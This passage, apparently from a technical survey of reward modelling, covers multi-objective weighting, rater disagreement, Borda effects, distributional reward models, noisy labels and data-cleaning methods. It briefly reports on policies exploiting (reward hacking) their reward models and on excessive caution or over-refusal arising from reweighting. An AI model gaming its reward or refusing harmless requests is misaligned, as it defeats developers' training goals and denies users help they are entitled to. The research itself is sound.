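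The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it ended slightly lower while compliance improved. But in the maths experiments, accuracy fell from its peak even though negative covariances were very rare. The formula describes a single small step, so it can't predict where a long run will end. It also doesn't explain why Qwen3-1.7B improved on all three aspects under most methods when two Qwen2.5 models did not. Lu and Jiang suggest that training is more likely to get stuck on easy objectives when a model rarely produces the best answer, but this is more speculative.

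The proposed remedy, COVER, monitors each aspect's covariance with the training signal and raises the aspect's weight when that covariance falls below a target. With the highest target for accuracy, the drop from peak accuracy on the maths problems shrank from 14.9 points to 10.1, and final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

At that setting, accuracy never reached its target covariance, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. COVER therefore worked largely by giving accuracy more weight as training went on, and the developer still had to choose to protect accuracy. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summarisation. It works best when an aspect declines slowly enough for the weights to adjust.

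### Who chooses the weights?

An early proposal was to let users choose how much weight each aspect gets. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained one model to follow weights for helpfulness and verbosity given in its instructions. During training, they picked weights at random, generated several answers, and trained the model on the answer with the highest weighted score. A user could then ask for helpful but concise answers with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. Suppose one answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 60 and 40. Their weighted scores are 20 and 24, so the second answer, which is more concise, is preferred. For a user who cared only about helpfulness, the first would be preferred.

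Letting users set the weights works for preferences they understand and can safely decide for themselves. Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that it works more generally, because people seldom think in explicit weights. They ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. Someone asking about warfarin also can't easily judge how much correctness to give up for completeness, since they may not know that a false claim about spacing doses could lead to a bleed.

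The automatic methods don't remove the choice either. Someone still has to pick the aspect to maximise and the fraction that sets the floors in MOPO, and the targets in COVER. Umer and colleagues derive their weights from preference pairs, so the weights reflect the raters' unstated priorities, which are the hardest to contest.

Named aspects with written weights are easier to contest because an expert such as a pharmacist can read them and object. But a weight's effect in training may differ greatly from its written value. Nobody could have known from the weights in the medical rubrics that training would reward naming one more item about eight times as strongly as it would penalize dropping the key recommendation.

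A developer who wants informed criticism could publish examples like these alongside the weights. One pair of warfarin answers might differ only in whether the false claim appears, and another only in whether the warning signs of a bleed appear, with the change in reward shown for each pair. The pharmacist could then see how much extra information offsets a dangerous error, and dispute that trade-off without understanding the training algorithm.

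## Is disagreement between raters an error or information?

Pharmacists who saw these examples might not agree about the trade-off, and the raters who label preference pairs often disagree too. They could split over the two warfarin answers for several reasons:

- **Slips.** A rater reads quickly and misses the false claim about spacing the doses.
- **An ambiguous prompt.** One rater thinks the user means a single tablet tonight, and another thinks of regular use.
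- **Different weights.** Two raters agree that the short answer is more correct and the long one more complete, but one cares more about correctness.
- **Different values.** One rater thinks a chatbot should send patients to a professional, and another thinks adults should get the facts and decide for themselves.

Of the causes of disagreement between raters, only a slip is a mistake that the rater would want to correct. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites psychological research on the other causes, which found that people can rationally reach different verdicts from the same evidence because they define the problem differently or weigh the same cues differently.

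### How much is carelessness?

One way to find out is to ask the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Their choices matched 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". A rater who has an 80% chance of choosing one answer, independently each time, would make the same choice twice 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Two raters who each had that same 80% chance would also agree only 68% of the time, so a good deal of disagreement can arise without any difference in taste.

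*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the other causes, examined two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Split pairs, in which raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had a clear preference, made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, including the ratings that HelpSteer2's developers had filtered out. The researchers read samples of split pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, often assigning several to one pair. The table shows six of the categories, and the other four concern refusals.

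| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not rater error. But they inferred the causes from the AI answers being compared, without asking the raters, and they had no category for inattention. If a rater clicks carelessly on a pair whose answers differ in length, the result looks like a disagreement about length. The study shows that the answers in most split pairs differ in ways people could disagree about, but not that these differences caused the disagreement.

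### What a 60 to 40 split hides

Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, regardless of why the raters disagree. The table compares two groups of raters who would produce this 60/40 split.

| | Every rater is 60% sure of A | 60% are certain of A, 40% of B |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Chance that a rater repeats her choice | 52% | 100% |
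| Users who get the answer they prefer if everyone gets A | 60% | 60% |
| The same if each user gets her own likelier choice | 60% | 100% |

Adapting to individuals gains nothing in the first group and 40 percentage points in the second. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this kind of comparison in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* to argue for reward models that adapt to each user. If every label for the pair came from a new rater, collecting more labels would not reveal which group the developer has. The developer needs several judgements from the same people and a record of who gave which.

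### The hidden Borda count

With more than two answers, pooling raters' choices can also change which answer ranks first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, instructions or passing mood. The paper proves that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an answer's average chance of being preferred to another answer.

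Minimizing the training loss adjusts each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answers with the highest actual averages get the highest scores.

Suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a long one second and a rambling one third, while 40% rank the long one first, the rambling one second and the short one third. The short answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The long answer beats the short one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. Without the rambling answer in the data, the short one would win. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that a Borda count can fail to pick an answer that beats every other one head to head.

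Raters could exploit this. If those who like the short answer falsely said they preferred the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's average would drop to 40% and the short answer would come first.

A more serious problem is that comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information wastes the time of 80% of users, a loss of 1 point for each, and is worth 10 points to the other 20%. On average, it is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor answers without it. If the information were worth only 3 points to the poorer students, the average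 would be −0.2 and leaving it out would be right, yet every label would be the same. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such labels.

Average benefit is not always the better standard, because it gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. If hidden context, such as a rater's slips, adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. Slips like the warfarin one don't meet this condition, because raters miss errors mainly in answers that contain them.

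Different reward models may also underrepresent the preferences of similar groups of people. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) estimated the "opinions" of seven reward models from the scores they gave to options in opinion surveys, then compared these with the views of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). A score for a bare survey option is only indirect evidence of how a chatbot trained on that reward model would behave.

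### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores.

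The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the bell-curve version, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels. This share fell to 0.53 when the researchers pooled the two sets without marking which was which, so the method detected the conflict from unmarked labels. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts written to trick chatbots. A cautious developer can rank answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores instead of the average.

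| Reward model trained on the pooled labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from penalising answers on which the labels conflicted.

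*Diverging Preferences* measured how other models scored such conflicts. A reward model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. In MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 76.0% of pairs where they were strongly split. When raters had split over whether to refuse a request, the judge chose the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A chatbot that consistently refused would therefore lose points on questions where people are divided.

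Zhang and colleagues also trained a bell-curve model, using ties and the strength of each preference. They tested how well it could distinguish pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored below 0.5. The bell-curve model was only modestly good at detecting disagreement, but it did so with no loss of accuracy.

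### Fixing the scale of the spread

The results are modest partly because comparisons can't determine the spread. Doubling every $\mu$ and every $\sigma$ leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by also labelling each answer as poor, middling or good, which amounts to checking its quality against two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If an answer has an 84% chance of passing the lower one and a 16% chance of passing the higher one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

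Several raters judged each comparison in their training data, and the training target was the share of raters who chose each answer. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref. PPE-P is a benchmark of human votes. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
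|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, share of votes | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| Bell curve | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 |
| Bell curve with quality labels | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 |

The quality labels brought a large gain on RewardBench, but on human votes they brought none over the simplest method. The labels came from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the other three models did not have them, so some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from a better account of disagreement. The gains on PPE-P were clearer with a larger dataset, HelpSteer3, where three versions of the method scored 61.4% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% for the best alternative.

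Fang and colleagues also trained policies against these reward models and scored the answers with a separate "gold" reward model. Policies trained on the majority-label model and the plain bell-curve model soon began to exploit those models, but policies trained on the version with quality labels did not. Because the gold model gives each answer a single score, the test can't show whether any of the policies served people with minority tastes better.

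### What do individuals add?

If disagreement comes from stable personal tastes, a reward model that knows the rater should predict her choices better. Barreto and colleagues describe each person by weights on a shared set of features. Their model learns the features from many raters, then estimates a new person's weights from a few of her choices. They tested it on simulated people rather than real raters, giving each a random liking or dislike for 13 properties of text, such as length or the number of adverbs. With ten choices per person, the model predicted about 70% of the remaining ones, while two large language models given the same examples did no better than chance.

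Real people have been harder to predict. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that the whole population shares and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the features of the answer, $\bar w$ for the shared weights, and $\delta_u$ for how user $u$'s weights differ from the shared ones. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows what the personal part contributes.

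On Community Alignment, the reward model that supplied the features was 64% accurate, and the shared weights raised accuracy by about 3 points. The personal weights changed that result by less than 0.1 points, even for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, estimating personal weights from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and using up to 50 comparisons never beat the shared weights. On PRISM, too, a user's own weights predicted her choices no better than another user's weights did.

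The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy on them rose from about 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the features express differently. The features may be a problem because they came from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found that features learned without distinguishing raters did not help to predict individuals. The test with planted preferences can't rule out this problem, because the researchers planted those preferences in the features themselves.

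An earlier method, LoRe, seemed to predict individual choices almost perfectly. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so a model could spot them without learning anyone's taste. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

### Do aspect scores explain the disagreement?

Aspect scores would explain disagreement between raters if the raters agreed on each aspect and differed only in how they weighted the aspects. A small human study by Cao and colleagues supports this. Seven people compared answers in 21 cases on which LLM judges had disagreed. Pairs of raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time but on particular attributes 92.8% of the time. LLM judges show a similar pattern. The researchers had chosen both the cases and the attributes, so the second figure may be unusually high.

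Raters of fiction, however, can disagree even on a single aspect. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models, overall and on five aspects, including authenticity and empathy. Agreement was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and checks suggested that the students had not been careless. They seem to have weighted the aspects differently, but they also disagreed about which story was better on individual aspects. People can usually tell which of two answers is more specific, but authenticity is a matter of taste, so scoring it separately does not resolve the disagreement.

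When Cao and colleagues fitted the LLM judges' weights to each dataset's labels, the 21 judges' average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Different weights therefore explain part of the mismatch, but the predictions still disagreed with 28% of labels on average. Labeling errors and mistaken attribute verdicts could both contribute to the remaining disagreement.

When people do differ mainly in how much weight they give each aspect, a developer can use separate scores to choose an answer for each user. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score each candidate answer on several attributes, then selects the one closest to a user's target profile. Matching a target level makes sense for verbosity but not for correctness, since a user asking about warfarin shouldn't get an answer chosen for being only moderately correct.

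### The case for majority labels

Majority labels are simple and remove many accidental errors. If each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority of three picks it 78% of the time. In *Diverging Preferences*, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels matched individual raters' choices slightly more often than one trained on every label (66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref). In Fang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on majority labels scored higher on RewardBench than models trained on vote shares when the training data was MultiPref, but lower when it was HelpSteer3 (77.7% against 79.4%). As predictions of human votes, the probabilities from the majority-label model trained on MultiPref were less accurate than a constant 50%, because the model had learned to be confident about pairs on which people disagree.

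A majority vote can also overrule the only rater who spotted an error. If two of three raters miss the false claim about warfarin, the majority label marks the dangerous answer as better, and the third rater's vote looks like noise.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets should preserve this variation. Keeping every label with an anonymous rater number takes little extra work, and a developer can still calculate the majority later. The developer can also send raters a sample of the pairs they disagreed on, with a pharmacist's note on any medical errors. A rater who now rejects the long warfarin answer had probably missed its mistake, while one who still prefers it has a different view of what matters, and the developer has to decide whether to act on that view.

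## How can a model be trained on labels that are partly wrong?

Some raters who chose the long warfarin answer would change their minds after reading the pharmacist's note, so their labels were mistakes. What a developer can do about such mistakes depends on whether they are random or systematic.

Suppose each rater prefers the short, correct answer but has a 20% chance of clicking the wrong one. The majority of three raters is then right 90% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always right. But if the false claim in the long answer is so plausible that 60% of raters choose that answer, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Collecting more labels therefore averages out random errors but makes a systematic error look more certain.

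Most techniques for noisy labels deal only with random errors, but hurried raters who favour length and Reddit users who follow earlier votes make systematic ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to both inconsistent labels and the tendency of neural networks to learn shortcuts such as length.

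### How many labels are wrong?

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Entries | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmful requests) | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
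| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions conflict with it, not from people rereading the answers. They therefore depend on how hard the labels are to predict. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs, but the table lists twice as many entries, so Cleanlab seems to have assessed each answer separately. Whether a mediocre answer is preferred depends on the answer it is compared with, so a classifier given only one answer will contradict many correct labels, and one that can only guess will contradict about half. The three datasets with low estimates instead have ratings that describe a single answer, such as how severe its harm is.

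The table is therefore weak evidence that nearly half of SHP's labels are wrong. Cleanlab can also miss systematic errors, because a classifier trained on the labels learns to predict those errors.

Asking people twice gives another estimate of the error rate. If raters in the repeat test from the previous section had fixed preferences and sometimes clicked on the wrong answer, their 68% consistency would imply an error rate of 20%. The true rate is probably lower, because a rater who finds two answers equally good can change her choice without making a mistake.

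Labels are more likely to be wrong when the two answers are close in quality. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and sorted 512 pairs by the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. GPT-4 then compared each pair 12 times. It matched the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. It gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs in the first group and fewer than 40% in the second. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but its inconsistency suggests that the pairs with small gaps are hard to judge.

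### Smoothed and debiased losses

The simplest remedies change the loss and keep all the data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the probability that a label points to the wrong answer. For each pair, let $L(\text{label})$ be the ordinary loss and $L(\text{reverse})$ the loss if the label had pointed the other way. Label smoothing mixes the two:

$$\text{smoothed loss} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) + \varepsilon\,L(\text{reverse}).$$

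With a flip rate of 0.2, the smoothed loss treats every label as 80% likely to be right. For a pair with one label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so training can push the model's probability for a wrong label close to 100%. The smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of 80%, at a score gap of about 1.4, which limits the effect of any one wrong label.

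Smoothing doesn't cancel the effect of the flips, however. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by subtracting the reverse loss instead of adding it:

$$\text{debiased loss} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reverse})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose careful raters would always choose answer A, the flip rate is 0.2, and the model is 90% sure that A is better. The ordinary loss is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ for a label that favours A and $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$ for one that favours B. The debiased losses are

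$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.105 - 0.2 \times 2.303}{0.6} = -0.627 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.8 \times 2.303 - 0.2 \times 0.105}{0.6} = 3.035.$$

Since 80% of the labels favour A, the average loss is $0.8 \times (-0.627) + 0.2 \times 3.035 = 0.105$, which equals the loss the model would have if every label were right. The last column of the table shows the model's confidence in A if training minimises the average loss.

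| Loss | On a right label | On a flipped label | Average | Resulting confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.545 | 80% |
| Smoothed | 0.545 | 1.863 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Debiased | −0.627 | 3.035 | 0.105 | 100% |

If labels are flipped at random at a constant rate below 50%, an ordinary reward model trained on enough data still scores A higher, but with less confidence than it should. Label smoothing lowers that confidence further, and only the debiased loss restores it.

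Debiasing takes more data, because its loss differs more between right and flipped labels, which makes the average slower to settle. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. A flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many pairs as clean data, a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

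They tested the method by using preference pairs to train GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive film reviews. After they reversed 40% of the labels, the reviews scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with debiasing, which matched the score with clean labels. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning. The scores were then 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the smoothed loss and 0.94 with the debiased loss.

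The gains were smaller on HH-RLHF, where nobody knows the flip rate. The researchers tried assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results with 0.1. A Llama 2 model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers rose by 51% with debiasing, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing. They gave no margin of error for these figures.

### When the flip rate is wrong

The debiased loss uses one flip rate for every pair. If a share $q$ of the labels for a pair favour answer A, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence in A is

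$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows what a model would learn about four pairs if the developer assumed a flip rate of 0.2.

| What produced the labels | Share that favours A | Learned confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, and 20% of labels are flips | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone prefers A, but the pair is hard and 35% are flips | 65% | 75% |
| No flips, and raters really split 70 to 30 | 70% | 83% |
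| A is better, but 60% of raters miss an error in B | 40% | 33% |

The correction is too weak for the hard pair, and it overstates the size of the majority when raters have different tastes. When most raters miss the same error, the correction does harm by raising the model's confidence in the worse answer from 60% to 67%.

Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. If everyone prefers A and only 10% of the labels are flipped, the formula gives an impossible 117% preference for A. The loss then has no minimum, so training keeps widening the score gap. If the developer assumes too low a rate, the model remains somewhat underconfident.

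Even with the correct flip rate, a large model could memorise the dataset, including the flipped labels, if each pair has only one label, because the debiased loss on that label falls without limit as the model becomes certain of it. The proof by Chowdhury and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the model's parameters and scores stay within fixed bounds.

In principle, a developer could collect enough labels to see how raters split on each pair. Lin and colleagues calculate that when raters are evenly divided on a pair, it takes 97 labels to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Few developers could afford that many labels for every pair in a dataset.

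### Asking how much better

Asking raters how strong their preference is is a cheaper way to identify doubtful labels, since people in the repeat test were less likely to make the same choice again when their preference was slight.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three common ways of using these graded labels:

- **A margin** requires a larger score gap for a stronger preference. The developer might subtract 3 from the gap for the strongest preference and 1 for "slightly better" before calculating the loss.
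- **A scaled loss** multiplies the loss by a number that rises with the strength of the preference, such as 1, 2 or 3.
- **Soft labels** treat the strongest preference as, say, a 95% chance that the answer is better, and "slightly better" as 75%. This is label smoothing with an amount that depends on the rater's answer.

The developer has to choose these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data instead, using ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the possible score gaps into ranges, one for each category. If $s$ is the gap and a category lies between thresholds $a$ and $b$, its probability is

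$$\text{sigmoid}(b-s) - \text{sigmoid}(a-s).$$

Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "much better" covers anything above 3. For a gap of 2, the model predicts a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "better", 20% of "slightly better" and 18% of a tie or a preference for the other answer. Training on a label of "slightly better" therefore moves the gap towards a modest value, while the ordinary loss would keep increasing it.

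Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, for a total of 12 average scores. The version that uses the same thresholds in both directions had the best score in 7 of them. On RewardBench, a Llama model trained this way on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3%, compared with 80.2% for the best of the three hand-tuned methods. But with the Mistral model, scaling the loss worked better on both datasets.

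The ordinal method also made fewer errors than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss (282 against 433 for the Llama model), and its errors had smaller score gaps, averaging 0.5 instead of 3.8. In reinforcement learning, a large gap in the wrong direction can push the policy towards worse outputs. Some of the difference in gap size may only reflect the scale of the scores, because the ordinal method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep all score gaps small, including those for correct choices.

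To test the effect of errors, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level. RewardBench scores hardly changed even when they moved every label, because the learned thresholds adjusted. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones also did little harm. Moving labels by a level imitates raters who use the scale differently, but not raters who consistently choose the longer answer, a bias that learned thresholds would not correct.

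### Removing doubtful pairs

A developer can also find suspicious labels and remove them. Lin and colleagues drop pairs for which a first reward model gives the two answers similar scores. They report that reward models trained on the remaining data led to better policies, as judged by GPT-4. Their filter uses only the size of the score gap, so it keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher, which other filters remove.

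Pan and colleagues compare each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning. They give each match between a label and a prediction a mismatch score, which is high when the meanings or the ratings differ, and leave a fixed share of the highest-scoring matches out of training. With 20% of the labels flipped on purpose, their method had an average squared error of 0.063 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best existing method. Artificial flips are probably easier to detect than real mistakes, which often have causes that affect many similar answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

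The broadest comparison is *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each version, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows some of the scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
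|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse labels that GPT-4o rejects | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of six reward models reject | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that all six reject | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
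| Keep 6,000 varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the labels that most of the reward models rejected gave the best score on all four datasets. The study tested five ways of finding suspicious labels and tried both removing and reversing the labels each one found. Removing them was better in 16 of 20 comparisons.

Reversing the labels that a filter flags as wrong can be worse than removing them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a filter flags 200 labels, of which 120 are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 80 errors among 800 labels, or 10%. Reversing the flagged labels leaves the same 80 errors and adds 80 new ones, so 16% of the 1,000 labels are wrong. By the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, the dataset is equivalent to about 510 clean pairs after removal, 460 after reversal and 360 if left alone. If 190 of the 200 flagged labels were wrong, reversal would be better,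 at about 920 clean pairs compared with 760 for removal.

Some of the benchmark's results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six reward models rejected halved the score, while removing every label that a majority rejected raised it by a third. Scores may vary considerably between training runs. The final scores also came from a reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the six used to select labels for removal.

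Filtering can remove the most useful pairs along with the errors. If a reward model gives both warfarin answers a 3, a filter for close pairs would discard a comparison that could teach the model to penalise false medical claims. A filter that relies on reward models that favour length might reject the label of the one rater who noticed the false claim. A developer can reduce this loss by sending a sample of the flagged pairs to an expert before deleting them.

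### Reversing labels for a stated reason

Reversing labels can work when the developer knows what is wrong with them. Movva and colleagues reversed LMArena votes that favoured harmful answers over refusals. This improved safety by 37% without reducing overall performance.

Both results come from RewardBench 2, which tests which answers a reward model scores higher, not what a chatbot trained with it would write. The test also counts refusing harmful requests as correct, a standard the researchers share but many of the voters seem to have rejected. The result therefore shows that relabelling a small number of pairs can replace the voters' standard with the developer's without making the reward model worse on average.

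An average score can hide excessive caution, a side effect of the reweighting by Wang, Donoway and Murfet. A developer who reverses votes against refusals should therefore test the model separately on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### A small careful dataset or a large noisy one?

If label errors are random, more pairs can make up for them. By the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, 20,000 pairs with 5% of labels wrong are worth about 16,000 clean pairs. A set of 50,000 pairs is worth less than that (12,500) if 25% of its labels are wrong, but more (24,500) if 15% are. Extra pairs with the same systematic error don't help.

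In the comparison of cleaning methods, training on 6,000 prompts chosen for their varied topics gave better results than training on the full dataset for three of the four datasets, including HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 pairs. Yeh and Li conclude that developers should put data quality first. But this selection method didn't check the labels, so its success may mean that large datasets contain a lot of repetition.

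The two HelpSteer datasets also suggest that careful rating improves a reward model. The original has about 37,000 rated answers, nearly twice as many as HelpSteer2, but only one rater for each, and it produced a much less accurate reward model. The prompts and answers differed too, so better ratings may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

### Which errors to fix first

Developers should look for systematic errors before they correct for random ones, because methods for correcting random errors can make systematic errors worse. The debiased loss strengthened the majority's mistake in the earlier example, and a filter based on a biased reward model may delete the labels that contradict the model's bias.

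A good start is to find out which features predict the labels and have experts relabel a random sample. If an expert disagrees with 20% of the labels in a sample of 300 pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The expert can also look for patterns in the errors. For medical questions, a pharmacist might find that most of the wrong labels favour the longer answer, or that raters usually miss errors about the timing of doses.

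The developer can then correct the data. Reversing labels makes sense when a clear rule identifies the wrong ones, for example when the preferred answer contains a known false claim. If it is less certain that a label is wrong, it is safer to remove the pair or ask more raters. Training on ties can reduce the model's reliance on a spurious feature such as length. Pairs that informed raters still disagree about should stay in the dataset, because their labels aren't mistakes.

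Graded labels or a debiased loss can handle the random errors that remain. The assumed flip rate should be at the low end of the experts' estimate, since too high a rate can make the model overconfident. The developer should also keep some of the experts' labels out of training. Otherwise the developer can only test the reward model against ordinary labels, and a model that has learned the raters' mistakes will do well on those.
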